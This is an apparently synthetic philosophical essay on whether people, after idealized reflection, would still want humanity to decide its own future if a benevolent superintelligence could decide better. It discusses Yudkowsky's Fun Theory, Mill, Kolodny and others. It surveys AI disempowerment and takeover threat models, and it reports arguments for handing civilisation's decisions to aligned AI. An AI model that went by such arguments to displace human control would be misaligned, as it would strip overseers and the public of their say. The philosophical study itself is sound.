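# Would people still want humanity to author its own future after ideal reflection?

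## The wish and what it would mean for it to survive reflection

Self-authorship means humanity deciding its own future rather than having a good one chosen for it. Many people want this, and some would want it even if a trustworthy superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, could decide better. It is harder to say whether they would still want it after idealized reflection. Idealized reflection is any imagined process that corrects a person's ignorance, inconsistency and bias to find out what the person would then want.

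There are three competing answers to whether the wish would survive reflection. The first is that it would, because making the future is part of what people value about having one. The second is that it would fade, because people who saw clearly would care how lives go and stop caring who arranged them. The third is that reflection does not settle the matter, because different reasonable ways of reflecting lead to different conclusions.

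The question matters now because *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms, states and consumers could hand one function after another to AI until humans no longer influence outcomes. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Aguirre, urges governments not to build the systems that would make this possible.

### The wish itself

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways AI systems could disempower people. In domination, the systems exercise illegitimate power over humans. In incapacitation, they undermine people's capacity to build good day-to-day lives, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding meaning. In disenfranchisement, humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

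People who want humanity to author its own future want to avoid disenfranchisement, but they also want enough people to share in the decisions that humanity can fairly be said to have made them. Bales counts any process in which humans play a central part as human influence, even the whims of a lone dictator, and few people who want humanity to decide its own future would settle for that.

Humanity can author its own future without making every decision. It could let machines run its power grids and do most of its science, as long as it sets the aims and can change its mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes effective human agency as the practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Officials could keep their titles and continue signing documents after humans had lost this ability.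 People still have this ability if they delegate power for a time and keep a realistic way of taking it back.

The wish for humanity to author its own future is different from the wish to be safe from AI, though people often confuse the two. Aguirre mostly argues from safety, citing concentrated power, weapons, war between states, and systems that escape control. He also writes that a superhuman AI might treat people well, "but the future would belong to it, not us." Even if the AI reliably treated people well, someone who wants self-authorship would have reason to object, while someone who wants only safety would not.

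The wish also differs from wanting good outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which the economy grows, crime and petty corruption fall and public services improve, while citizens become less and less able to influence how the state governs them. They regard the economic version as an enormous loss of human potential, even if the quality of life never drops below its present level. This judgment seems to combine the wish with a concern for outcomes, because in their example most economic activity ends up serving goals that mean nothing to humans, so people lose a better outcome as well as control.

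The remaining confusion is with running one's own life. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people as "happy slaves" who let an AI choose their dinner, their partner, their job and their vote. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) also works at the personal scale, asking when leaning on an AI leaves a user with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not authentically the user's own. Personal autonomy and self-authorship can come apart in both directions. A foreign resident with no vote may run her own life entirely and have no say in where the country is going, while a conscript in a democracy has a say in the country's direction and very little in how he spends Tuesday. (The vote in the "happy slaves" example belongs to both kinds, which is partly why people confuse them.)

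### The benevolent-AI case

Nearly every argument for human control is at least partly about risk. The AI might have the wrong goals, make mistakes nobody can correct, or serve a small group. While any of these risks remains, a person who says that humans should decide may only mean that things would go better that way. Self-authorship would then have instrumental value, for what it brings about. The wish discussed here is for self-authorship as something with intrinsic value, for its own sake.

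To tell the two apart, we have to imagine the risks away. In the benevolent-AI case, a superintelligence is trustworthy and produces outcomes at least as good as humans would. This case tests whether people lose anything when it sets the course. The AI has to be permanently trustworthy, because otherwise the power to take back control would still be useful as insurance. "Outcomes" has to mean everything about a future except who chose it, because counting self-authorship as part of a good outcome would mean assuming an answer.

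Some writers doubt that much would be lost if people handed decisions to AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues, asks whether doing so is bad when the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts on people's interests. Its author thinks that refusing could be a grave mistake, and compares leaving decisions to humans with letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. The research group Forethought similarly argues that a handover to AIs that pursue the good need only be better than the alternative, which may well be poor. Both arguments rest on the AI's doing better, so neither separates the wish for humanity to author its own future from the wish for good outcomes. The reply even lists among the benefits of aligned AI that it could increase humans' effective control of their situation, which suggests that its author places some value on control.

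A cleaner comparison holds everything equal except who chose the future. Consider two futures in the year 2300. Both contain ten billion people who live to about 120 in equal comfort, free to speak, worship, marry, travel and work as they like. Both have cities on Mars, half of Earth's land is wild, and the human genome has changed little. In the self-authored future, people arrived at this through elections, treaties, bad compromises and changes of mind. In the provided future, a superintelligence worked out the same course in an afternoon and carried it through. It tells people the truth about this and fixes what it can when they complain about their own lives, but nothing they say about Mars, the wilderness or the genome would change the plan.

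The two futures match in health, wealth and personal liberty, meaning what people may do with their own lives. People could dispute whether they match in every kind of freedom. Bales notes that on one understanding, the ability to control others illegitimately counts as domination even if nobody uses it. A person who takes that view may call the inhabitants of the provided future unfree. That objection is close to the wish itself, so it would be a mistake to rule it out by definition.

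Anyone who prefers the self-authored future here gives self-authorship some weight, though it could be small. We can write the worth of a future as *G* + *wS*, where *G* is the worth of everything apart from authorship, *S* runs from 0 (humans have no influence on the course) to 1 (humans set it), and *w* is the weight a person gives to authorship. Both futures in the pair have the same *G*, so any *w* above zero favours the self-authored one. If the superintelligence would instead achieve a *G* higher by an amount *d* than humans would, the preference for self-authorship holds only while *w* is greater than *d*. Someone could sincerely want humanity to author its own future and still give that up for an end to ageing. The formula is crude, since some people would not give up self-rule for any benefit, but it separates two possible results of reflection: *w* could fall to zero, or it could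 stay above zero but be too small to change the choice.

### Three ways of imagining reflection

An ideal advisor is a fully informed, clear-thinking version of a person who says what the actual person should want. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) reaches this idea by correcting simpler accounts of a person's good. A person's good cannot just be what he desires, because he may desire a drug without knowing its long-term effects. It might instead be what he would desire if he had full information, the capacity to understand it, experience of every life open to him, and sound reasoning about means. But this informed self may be too different from him for its desires to guide his life. If a labourer's informed self has learned higher mathematics and loves proving theorems, that tells the labourer little about how to live. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore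 proposed, in 1986, to ask what the informed self would want the actual person to want. For self-authorship, the question is whether people who had experienced life in both futures would want their present selves to go on caring who chooses. Critics doubt that the idea of such an advisor is coherent.

Reflective equilibrium, which needs no such superior being, is the state people reach when they have adjusted their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the method, which is John Rawls's, usually starts from considered judgments, those people make when they are reasonably well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. Someone who judges that the provided future lacks something, but also accepts the principle that only the quality of lives matters, has to revise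 one or the other. In the wide form of the method, they consider every plausible principle and the arguments for and against it before deciding which to revise. Philosophers still disagree about whether a person's initial judgments deserve a weak presumption in their favour. If they do, people who start out with the wish would keep it when the arguments are closely balanced.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to everyone at once. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligence act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer together. In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a good sense Fred wants box B. The superintelligence would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*,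 a later restatement, contrasts the near-universal wish not to be turned into paperclips with wishes about pizza toppings, which might never converge and which the superintelligence should leave alone. It is not at all obvious which of these the wish for self-authorship resembles. Yudkowsky listed keeping humankind "ultimately in charge of its own destiny" among the proposal's aims.

### Four possible results

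Reflection might leave the wish as it is. It might also remove the wish, so that people were content to leave the choice of their future to someone else as long as it turned out well.

Third, people might keep the wish in a narrower form. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. After reflection, people might want only a veto and the right to dismiss the AI. Or they might want to make only the decision to hand over control. Aguirre allows for such a decision, saying that humanity may eventually choose to build systems more like wise benefactors than tools, provided that humanity as a whole makes the choice deliberately. People might also want to control only part of space. Forethought suggests a deal in which current human values govern the surrounding region while AIs devote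 distant regions to producing the most value. Much of the original wish survives if people can really use a power to dismiss the AI, but rather little survives if they vote once and AI then manages their affairs for a billion years.

The last possible result is that reflection leaves the wish undetermined. A person who read the arguments in one order would keep the wish, the same person reading them in another order would drop it, and nothing makes either order the right one. In that case there is no result to find, which is different from there being one that nobody has found yet. A wish is reflectively stable if people would keep it under many reasonable ways of reflecting.

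### Five marks of a stable wish

Nobody can reflect ideally, so the evidence has to be indirect. Five signs would each make it more likely that the wish would survive ideal reflection.

1. It outlasts the removal of distrust. If people oppose rule by AI only because they expect error or betrayal, their opposition should shrink as they come to accept that neither will happen. The difficulty is that people whom a researcher asks to suppose a trustworthy machine may not manage to suppose it.

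2. It fits people's other judgments. People routinely let doctors, central banks and navigation software decide for them, which seems to count against the wish. Many also object to paternalism, the practice of overriding or replacing people's choices for their own good, and that seems to count for it.

3. People who have lived both ways keep it. Their testimony is valuable and hard to read. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting, often unawares, to the options he happens to have, and it could make people content with whichever arrangement they live under. A transformative experience changes what a person values and has a character that nobody can know beforehand. If a life under AI guidance is like that, the person who goes in and the person who reports back may be using different standards.

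4. It appears across cultures. A parochial wish is one that people hold only because of a particular culture, period, or gap in knowledge or experience. A wish found in very different societies is less likely to be parochial, though whole species can share a mistake.

5. It persists or grows when people learn and deliberate. This is the nearest thing to reflection that anyone can watch. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion. A weekend of discussion is a long way from full information, but the direction in which opinions move is informative.

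The marks can conflict, and some matter more than others. If a wish appeared in every culture but consisted everywhere of distrust, it would have the fourth mark but not the first, and it would be only instrumental. A wish that outlasted distrust in only a few cultures would be harder to judge. It might be parochial, or those cultures might have noticed something the others missed.

### Why the wish's origin does not decide the matter

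Suppose psychologists showed that people want self-authorship because their ancestors suffered under bad rulers for thousands of generations. That would not be enough to show that the wish is just a leftover reflex. Yudkowsky points out that every statement about what matters comes from a human brain and has a physical explanation, and that this does not devalue it. The concern that lives go well has an evolutionary history too. If a causal history were enough to discredit a value, it would discredit the concern for outcomes along with the wish to choose them, so it would not support the view that only outcomes matter.

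Where a wish comes from matters when learning it would change a person's mind. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and believes he is protecting others. His real motive is hatred, which he thinks is never a reason to kill. If the hatred faded, the decision would horrify him. By contrast, a parent who learns which hormones bind parents to infants goes on loving the child. Learning that the wish for humanity to author its own future came from a history of bad rulers could have either effect. People who think past misrule is no reason to refuse a ruler who will never misrule might drop the wish, while others might still want a say in what happens next.

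## The case that the wish survives: Fun Theory

Fun Theory is Yudkowsky's name for a series of blog essays he wrote in the winter of 2008–2009 about what would make a very good future worth living in. LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 of them, on subjects from boredom to love. Two of them, *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) and *Free to Optimize* (2009), give reasons to think that people would not want a superintelligence to do everything for them, even if it did so kindly and well. If the reasons are good, they support the view that the wish for self-authorship would survive ideal reflection.

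Yudkowsky uses "fun" to mean something close to what the Greeks called eudaimonia, a life that goes well, and facts outside the head count towards it. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked him whether a person could be in the same brain state in two situations and yet have more fun in one of them, Yudkowsky said yes, since it might depend on whether the woman the person loves is real or a puppet with no inner life. This matters because a superintelligence could easily give people the feeling of running their own civilisation. Yudkowsky wants "to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do", a preference he shares with people who would refuse Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience on request.

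The theme goes back to an earlier essay in the series, *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008). Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while modern people depend on tools they could not make and do not understand. Yudkowsky grants that civilisation needs specialists now, but he sees no reason for this dependence to keep growing once people have power to spare.

In these essays, Yudkowsky argues mostly by describing a future, changing some feature of it, and asking readers whether, on reflection, they would want that for themselves and others. The series therefore records the reflection of one writer and his commenters, and it is evidence of what people in general would want after reflection only if others would reach the same conclusions.

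### The Culture and the extra lion

*Amputation of Destiny* is about the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels that has abolished money and want. Its people live in perfect health for about four hundred years, choose how they look, and have glands that release pleasant drugs on command. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the large ships and habitats. Banks thought well of the Culture, but wrote that the one desire it could not satisfy from within was the urge not to feel useless. The Culture responds to that urge by sending people and machines to improve less advanced civilisations.

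Yudkowsky finds several things wrong with the Culture. Its elaborate games have no lasting consequences. People get what they want by asking a Mind. They get no smarter as they age, and after about four centuries they choose to die; he suspects the two are connected. The Culture's good works do not help much, because a Mind could do them better and faster, and because a society that needs victims elsewhere to justify its existence will have a problem when there are none left.

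Yudkowsky's main complaint is that the Culture has extra Minds, just as Narnia has "an extra lion". In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children join the talking lion Aslan against the White Witch. Aslan musters the army before they arrive and defeats her himself, leaving the children little to do. Without him they would have had to lead the army, and Yudkowsky thinks the plot would have made more sense.

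An imaginary science-fiction fan protests that the real trouble is the Minds' meddling. The fan says that they use people as pawns and that a better society would have laws against it. Yudkowsky replies that this is not his point. He asks whether people wouldn't prefer to have the same technology, health, lifespan, wealth, freedom and opportunity with no Minds around. The fan objects that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the rest. Yudkowsky answers that the fan has then admitted that the Minds are a necessary evil that people accept to get the other things.

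This is close to the comparison between the self-authored and the provided future, and anyone who shares Yudkowsky's answer seems to give authorship some weight. But the Minds both steer the Culture and outshine its people. A Mind that stayed out of politics but wrote better symphonies than anyone alive would still take away people's standing as main characters, while a hidden machine with no personality could fix the course of history without anyone feeling outshone. So someone who would dislike living beside the Minds may only dislike being second-rate, which is about status rather than authorship.

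The Narnia comparison has a further weakness. Readers want the children to matter because they are reading a story, but the Narnians, after a hundred years of winter, would presumably accept rescue by the lion. *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky's summary of the series for novelists and futurists, says that gods who displace a human protagonist are undesirable in fiction "and probably in real life". The argument depends heavily on the claim about real life, which the summary makes only tentatively.

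The essay also presents a choice about the actual future. Existing humans could stay on as the main characters, become more intelligent at whatever pace suits a good life, and eventually decide what sort of galaxy to make and who should live in it. Or a superintelligence could make that decision for them and start creating Minds right away. Yudkowsky prefers the slower course. He thinks such preferences are not conclusive but are highly informative, because people have only their preferences to build a future from.

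It would be easy to mistake this for hostility to AI, and he spends much of the essay denying it. He does not want to forbid minds greater than human or to keep them in chains. He expects people to grow into such minds, and thinks it obvious that the Culture's citizens ought to. Nor does the bare existence of superior beings trouble him, since he believes the universe is large enough to contain plenty already. He wants someone to build a superintelligence, though preferably an unconscious one at first, because creating a new kind of sentient mind is an act that nobody can undo. He also refuses to create, on his own authority, a being that might decide humanity had passed on the torch. (CEV leaves such decisions open for the same reason.)

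The preference he defends also has a time limit, since he says that people now alive might like to remain the main characters "for now". On his account, the narrower wish that survives reflection is for humans to grow up first and then settle the question of their successors themselves. Aguirre comes close to this view in allowing that humanity might one day choose wise benefactors.

### When more help constrains less

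An unconscious superintelligence would not outshine people, at least not socially, but it could still steer their future. *Free to Optimize* addresses that problem.

Yudkowsky uses "optimize" to mean squeezing the future into the states one prefers. A helper pushes the future in roughly the same direction as the person being helped. Human helpers have limited power to do this. Parents cannot foresee everything their children might do for themselves, so they leave some of it for the children to do. A superintelligence might leave nothing. Yudkowsky sees two dangers. Help can be so strong that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them. It can also seem so reliable that people stop exerting themselves even though there is plenty left for them to do, as happens with some heirs to hundred-million-dollar trust funds.

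A helper could pretend that it will not step in, to keep people alert. Yudkowsky remarks that this did not work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US central bank, and that people may prefer not to be deceived anyway. Letting people refuse the help would not fully solve the problem either, because, according to *31 Laws of Fun*, an easy way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real even to those who decline the easy way.

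He illustrates the broken link with money. An AI predicts that a man will earn $999,750 if left to himself. It aims to ensure he has at least $1,000,000, so it gives him $250 and he earns the rest. By one measure, he earned 99.975% of the money. But if he had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given him the whole million. Under this policy, he ends up with $1,000,000 or what he would earn by his own efforts, whichever is larger, so his efforts change the total only if they would earn him more than $1,000,000.

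Now suppose the AI gives him a flat $1,000,000 whatever he is going to do. His total is *E* + 1,000,000, or $1,999,750 here, and each dollar he earns adds a dollar to it.

| He earns | Total if the AI tops him up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

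The flat gift is four thousand times as large as the $250, yet his choices affect the total as much as they did before. The top-up constrains him because it adjusts to cancel the effect of his choices. The same thing happens to people who lose a dollar of benefits for every dollar they earn in wages.

Some people will deny that the $250 took anything from him. The AI has handed over the money and gone, and if he stops working now, he will have $250 and no million, so surely his effort matters. The disagreement is over what to hold fixed when asking what would have happened if he had not worked. Yudkowsky connects it with Newcomb's problem, in which a very accurate predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects a person to take that box alone and leave behind an open one containing $1,000. Some people would take both boxes, since the contents are already fixed and the extra thousand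 is free. They will treat the $250 as fixed too, so the man's total is *E* + 250. Others, including Yudkowsky, would take only the closed box, since people who do that come away rich. They let the AI's forecast vary with the man's decision, so his total is max(*E*, 1,000,000).

This dispute loses most of its importance when a superintelligence governs. The AI in the example acts once, on a forecast, and leaves. In the provided future, the AI would stay, watch what people did and correct the result afterwards, so their choices would make no difference to the outcome on either view.

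The example also clarifies *S*, the measure of how far humans set the course. *S* can be high in a world full of machine assistance, as long as different human choices would have led to a different future. If machines rarely act only because people happen to be heading where the machines would otherwise steer them, *S* can be close to zero.

Yudkowsky himself raises an awkward consequence. Suppose the AI gives the man the flat million because it has calculated that he will then have exactly $1,999,750, the total it wants. The gift and the total are the same as before, but he has lost his influence again, since a lazier man would have got a bigger gift. So he seems to care about the AI's reasoning as well as its actions, which raises the question of how anyone could help him. Yudkowsky answers that it depends on the kind of help. If he were trying to cure cancer, he would not mind whether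 he or an AI found the cure, but in making a life he cares about the journey. A commenter suggested a less mysterious way to describe the man's concern, which is that he cares what the AI would have done if he had worked more or less, and that is a fact about its conduct.

Another commenter thought the loss was exaggerated. The idle man and the industrious man lead very different lives even if both end up with a million dollars, so the choice between idleness and work matters. The same could be true of a civilisation that can choose its route but not its destination. That might satisfy people who value authorship for the sake of the route, but it would not satisfy someone who wants humanity to choose where it ends up.

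### Better rules and no meddling

Yudkowsky takes his remedy from law. The usual rationale for following precedent is that people need to know how courts will rule before they can make contracts and plans. Gravity is useful in the same way. It works the same for everyone, so instead of praying for it to spare an aeroplane, engineers learn how it works and use it for their own purposes. A superintelligence could likewise give people a world with better background rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and then leave them to make their own futures in it.

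He offers this as a minimum that any other solution ought to match. He admits that modern legal systems fall well short of it, since nobody can know all the regulations. He suggests a constitutional limit on the law's length, so that one person could read all of it in a month while sleeping eight hours every night.

Besides being stable and simple, the rules have to be like gravity in another way: they can't adjust to each person's choices to secure a particular result. A rule that tops everyone up to a million dollars is stable and very simple, but it has the same flaw as the AI with the $250.

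One commenter feared that rules good enough for a utopia would be so complicated that people would in effect be living inside an alien mind. The reply was that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. That seems an adequate answer to the worry about complexity, but the rules would settle a great deal, and an AI would still be writing them. Another commenter wrote, "What I want are fundamental choices", as opposed to choices inside a scheme that the AI has devised.

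Foresight makes the difficulty worse. If a superintelligence compares sets of rules by the histories they lead to, then choosing the rules means choosing a history, and it is back in the position of the AI that wanted exactly $1,999,750. It could perhaps choose rules for their general merits and not select among the details. A more dependable safeguard would be to give people the power to amend the rules afterwards, which would fulfil most of the wish. Otherwise they would have a large say, but only within limits they did not set.

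Later writers have stayed close to this arrangement. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares argued in 2022 that permanently giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse, but that needing one does not mean having it do everything. He found it plausible that a well-aligned system would put up some guardrails and hand many of the choices back to ordinary humans. But he did not treat human authorship as worth sacrificing much for. When he imagined humans doing well without superintelligence, he pictured them doing much the same things it would have done, only "the long way".

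In 2026, commenters on *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, disagreed about whether humans would be in control under such an arrangement. One could imagine good futures in which a single superintelligence enforces hard boundaries, especially against building other superintelligences, and allows people a lot of agency within them. The commenter listed a "Fun Theory Utopia" as an example but would not exactly call it humans remaining in control. A reply sharply distinguished losing control from delegating it, and said that people have only delegated control if they can grow, at their own pace, towards taking back control of meaningful resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which people cannot do this, and considers it a likely outcome if AI development continues as it is going. In that future, AIs that are slightly well disposed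 to humanity let people live as well as rather meagre resources allow, but the disempowerment never ends.

### People who outgrow the rest

Yudkowsky wants people to grow into greater minds gradually. A commenter called Zubon pointed out that, out of six billion people, at least one would want to do it immediately, and that person could then make everyone else's efforts superfluous, just as an artificial Mind would have. Keeping artificial Minds away would only mean that the problem came from an enhanced person instead. Zubon added that a morality would be odd if it restricted one person's intelligence because another was not ready for anyone so clever.

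Yudkowsky had already seen this as a problem of competition: to keep up with the others, each person has to grow faster than he would like. He suggested that a superintelligence could separate those who grow too fast from the rest, or slow down their subjective time so that they live through fewer moments while the rest catch up. Other commenters objected that people would care a great deal about how fast they were running, and that a society whose members ran at different speeds would splinter into groups that could not easily deal with one another. Someone would also still be the most capable, and the rest would know it. One commenter proposed creating vast numbers of new people with little interest in status, so that every existing person could be impressive somewhere. That might cure the feeling of being overshadowed, but it would do nothing for self-authorship, and it looks rather like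 the "cute little roles" that Yudkowsky disliked in the Culture.

A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a more modest future in which some humans rise to various levels. The higher they rise, the more closely their aims must match the interests of those below them. The people at the bottom live as housecats do now, cared for among creatures whose actions they cannot understand.

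Zubon's objection counts more against the wish for status than against the wish for self-authorship. Humanity would still be writing its own future if some people became far more capable, as long as everyone kept a share in the decisions. If the most capable decided alone, the wish would go unmet, even with no machine in charge. Yudkowsky's answer raises another problem, because how fast people may grow is one of the largest questions about humanity's course, and in his scheme a superintelligence would enforce the limit. It would matter a great deal whether humans had agreed on that limit first.

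### Whose reflection

*Free to Optimize* mentions one piece of outside evidence, which Yudkowsky distrusts. A commentary in the book *Evolutionary Origins of Morality* said that animals, other things being equal, would rather reward themselves than have a caretaker reward them, and called this the Premack principle. Yudkowsky noticed that this isn't the Premack principle, which is that an animal will do something it seldom does in return for the chance to do something it does often. Psychologists do have a finding roughly like the one the commentary described, called contrafreeloading. Rats, pigeons and many other animals will often work for some of their food when the same food is free beside them, though domestic cats tend not to. A common explanation is that working teaches the animal about its food supply, so the preference may be instrumental. The comparison with humans is also limited,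 because rats have no view about who should decide their species' future.

Everything else in the argument rests on introspection. Yudkowsky reports no survey, and his own readers did not all reach the same conclusion. One commenter definitely wanted to share a playing field with new superintelligences, for the sake of diversity. Another, Robin, observed that Yudkowsky's intuitions about good futures differed greatly from those of many readers, and probably more from those of humanity at large. Robin saw little evidence that this was because Yudkowsky was closer to reflective equilibrium. Without arguments, Robin said, these visions were wish lists. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know what an argument about ultimate values could be, beyond sharing the mental images that call up the preference.

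The method is fair, since philosophers who seek reflective equilibrium also start from judgments about cases. But Robin doubted that the judgments were typical, and more images will not show whether they are. In the same discussion Yudkowsky listed the possible explanations for such a divergence. He might be an "evil mutant", or he might have reflected further than other people, made an unusual mistake, or arrived at values that are uncommon but consistent with one another. Carl Shulman suggested that a childhood of science fiction and Modern Orthodox Judaism could have given him unusual basic values. Yudkowsky agreed that this would fit the last explanation, if the values were neither mistaken nor the ones that everybody reaches in the end. In that case reflection would confirm the wish in him but might remove it from someone who grew up differently, and neither would have made an error.

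Yudkowsky says openly that the argument also depends on present human emotions. *31 Laws of Fun* gives two ways to protect people from vastly superior minds: keep those minds out of human affairs, or change people so that being unnecessary does not bother them. If future people could be happily unnecessary, the wish might last only as long as humans stay as they are now. But altering people to remove a desire is different from their giving it up after reflection. If a drug stopped parents from caring about their children, that would not show that reflection would do the same.

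Near the end of the dialogue about the money, the speaker who objects to the $250 says, "My utility function is not up for grabs." (A utility function ranks outcomes by how much someone wants them.) This is a reasonable reply to a critic who finds the preference inconvenient or odd, because nobody is obliged to want simpler things. But it is poor evidence of what people would want after reflection. Fred could have said the same about box A before he learned where the diamond was, and people who care only about how lives go can say it with as much justification.

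The argument's largest gap is in moving from one person's life to the life of the species. The commenter who welcomed new superintelligences also argued that someone who will never be the main character has no reason to mind who is. Hardly anybody now alive has a noticeable influence on the course of humanity. Yudkowsky himself contrasts our ancestors, who had some real control over the politics of a band of about fifty, with citizens who could never argue Congress out of a bad decision. It is clear from the money example why someone would want his own fortune to depend on his own work. The provided future could give him that, since its inhabitants can build houses, raise children and fail in business by their own efforts, and the superintelligence need not make up anyone's shortfall. It takes a further step to want humanity's course to depend on humanity's decisions when one's own part in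 them is perhaps a ten-billionth. Yudkowsky uses examples involving a lion and spaceships to make that step attractive, but he gives little argument for it.

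## The case that the wish fades: outcomes are what matter

Some people would not take that further step. They want people to live long, free and interesting lives, and they have supported self-rule because it tends to produce such lives. If they came to accept that a superintelligence would produce them just as reliably, they might have no reason left to care who decided. Their *w*, the weight they give to authorship, would then fall to zero, and they would not feel they had given anything up.

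### The usual reasons for self-rule

One classic defence of self-rule begins with something close to the benevolent-AI case. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed a common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. He pointed out that the despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good. He then supposed, for the sake of argument, that such a ruler existed, and still thought that people should govern themselves.

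Mill's reasons for self-rule mostly concern what it brings about. He argued that rulers overlook the interests of people who cannot stand up for themselves. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that an ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Choosing also develops people's judgment, foresight and self-control, which weaken when they let others choose for them. Mill feared that under a good despot a whole nation would become mentally passive.

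The fear of neglect does not apply to a benevolent AI, since it would neglect nobody. The point about knowledge mostly does not apply either. A superintelligence might understand people's circumstances better than they do, and where it did not, it could ask them. Asking people what they want does not require giving them power. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, the philosopher Arneson (2019) imagines a one-party state whose citizens cannot vote the party out but may organise, petition the government and submit proposals to it.

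Mill's argument about character is harder to set aside. He thought people got much of their political education from modest duties such as jury service and parish office, and an AI that set the course of civilisation could leave all of those to humans. If such duties are enough, people in the provided future could be as active and self-reliant as people in the self-authored one. But perhaps people become like that only by being responsible for their common future. In that case, no AI could produce the same character by other means, and the two futures could not differ only in authorship. Self-authorship would be irreplaceable, though still valuable only for its effects.

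The evidence on Mill's speculation is poor. Arneson mentions that the philosopher Jason Brennan finds no confirmation of it in studies of actual democracies. Arneson replies that the question is how the same society would have turned out under another regime, which is much harder to study.

Arneson thinks we should judge every political regime as a tool, entirely by how its consequences compare with those of the alternatives. His earlier essay *Democracy is not intrinsically just* opens with a line from a Bertolt Brecht play, that "things belong to people who are good for them". He favours democracy because he expects it to give better results, and those results include more than good laws. Experts might write better laws and still leave people worse off, if having the vote makes citizens more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate. In the benevolent-AI case the superintelligence matches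 all these benefits, so someone who wanted self-rule only to get them would have no reason to object.

An instrumentalist about government can still have a *w* above zero. Arneson notes that judging regimes by their results leaves open which results count, and that a person could judge them by how far people live as equals. By the same reasoning, a person could count humanity's authorship of its future among the results worth having. A *w* of zero requires the further belief that authorship is not worth having in itself. The instrumental arguments for democracy don't establish that belief, since they show only that people had plenty of other reasons to want self-rule.

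### Equality is not enough

Other philosophers think democracy also has intrinsic value. Kolodny (2014) argues in *Rule Over None II* that this value lies in social equality rather than self-government. By social equality he means that citizens do not stand above or below one another as they would in a caste system.

That is a good reply to someone who proposes a kindly human dictator, but a much weaker one to someone who proposes rule by a superintelligence. As Arneson points out, Kolodny's ideal requires that people have equal influence, not that they have any. If a random process that nobody controlled settled every political question, no citizen would be above another. The inhabitants of the provided future are equal in the same way, because none of them has any say over the plan.

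A follower of Kolodny could answer that the superintelligence stands above everyone. This depends on whether an AI can be anyone's social superior. A conscious Mind that expected deference might be one, while an unconscious system of the sort Yudkowsky wanted people to build first might not. *Democracy and Social Equality* questions whether even human rulers must be social superiors, arguing that unequal political power is at best contingently related to social inequality.

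A defender of self-authorship therefore needs a different argument. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl imagine that a reliable deity has written an algorithm that produces perfectly just laws from a country's social conditions. They think a society as unjust as ours would have weighty reasons to replace its legislature with the algorithm, but that something important would still be lost. The loss can't be one of equality, because everyone would be equally powerless. Nor would anyone have started coercing the citizens, because an algorithm is not an agent. They conclude that citizens would lose joint authorship of their political life, which is valuable in the way that authorship of one's private life is.

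Their example isolates the wish very well, though only on the scale of one country. Lovett and Zuehl acknowledge that some philosophers find it too fantastic to judge, and they offer a more familiar parallel in constitutional clauses that the living cannot easily change. The people who wrote these clauses are dead and dominate nobody, yet many citizens feel the clauses are undemocratic. Kolodny thinks any problem with them is instrumental. Someone who cares only about outcomes can say the same about the algorithm, and argue that people feel a loss because every unchangeable law they have known was liable to go wrong. The example can't rule this out because it relies on the feeling in dispute.

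Kapelner, in a thesis on the value of democracy, argues that ruling justly together lets citizens act for one another's good, and that this mutual service is valuable for its own sake. If a superintelligence established justice for everyone, that value would be lost, because people would receive justice without having done anything for each other.

### A price in lives

Even if authorship has some value, an outcome-minded critic can ask what people would give up for it. Suppose that for a century the world has 8 billion people and 60 million deaths a year, about the present number. Even with excellent medicine and excellent AI advice, some small share of those deaths would occur if humans set the course but not if a superintelligence did.

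| Share of deaths that only AI direction would prevent | Deaths each year | Deaths in a century | Each person's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60,000 | 6 million | about 1 in 130,000 |
| 1% | 600,000 | 60 million | about 1 in 13,000 |
| 10% | 6 million | 600 million | about 1 in 1,300 |

At one per cent, a century of self-authorship would lead to deaths on the scale of the Second World War. The dead would include small children and people who never cared who was in charge. It would be hard to tell their families that the deaths were worth it because humanity had made its own decisions. Yet 600,000 deaths a year is only about half the number on the world's roads, which societies accept for the sake of fast travel. The same figure can seem monstrous or tolerable depending on the comparison.

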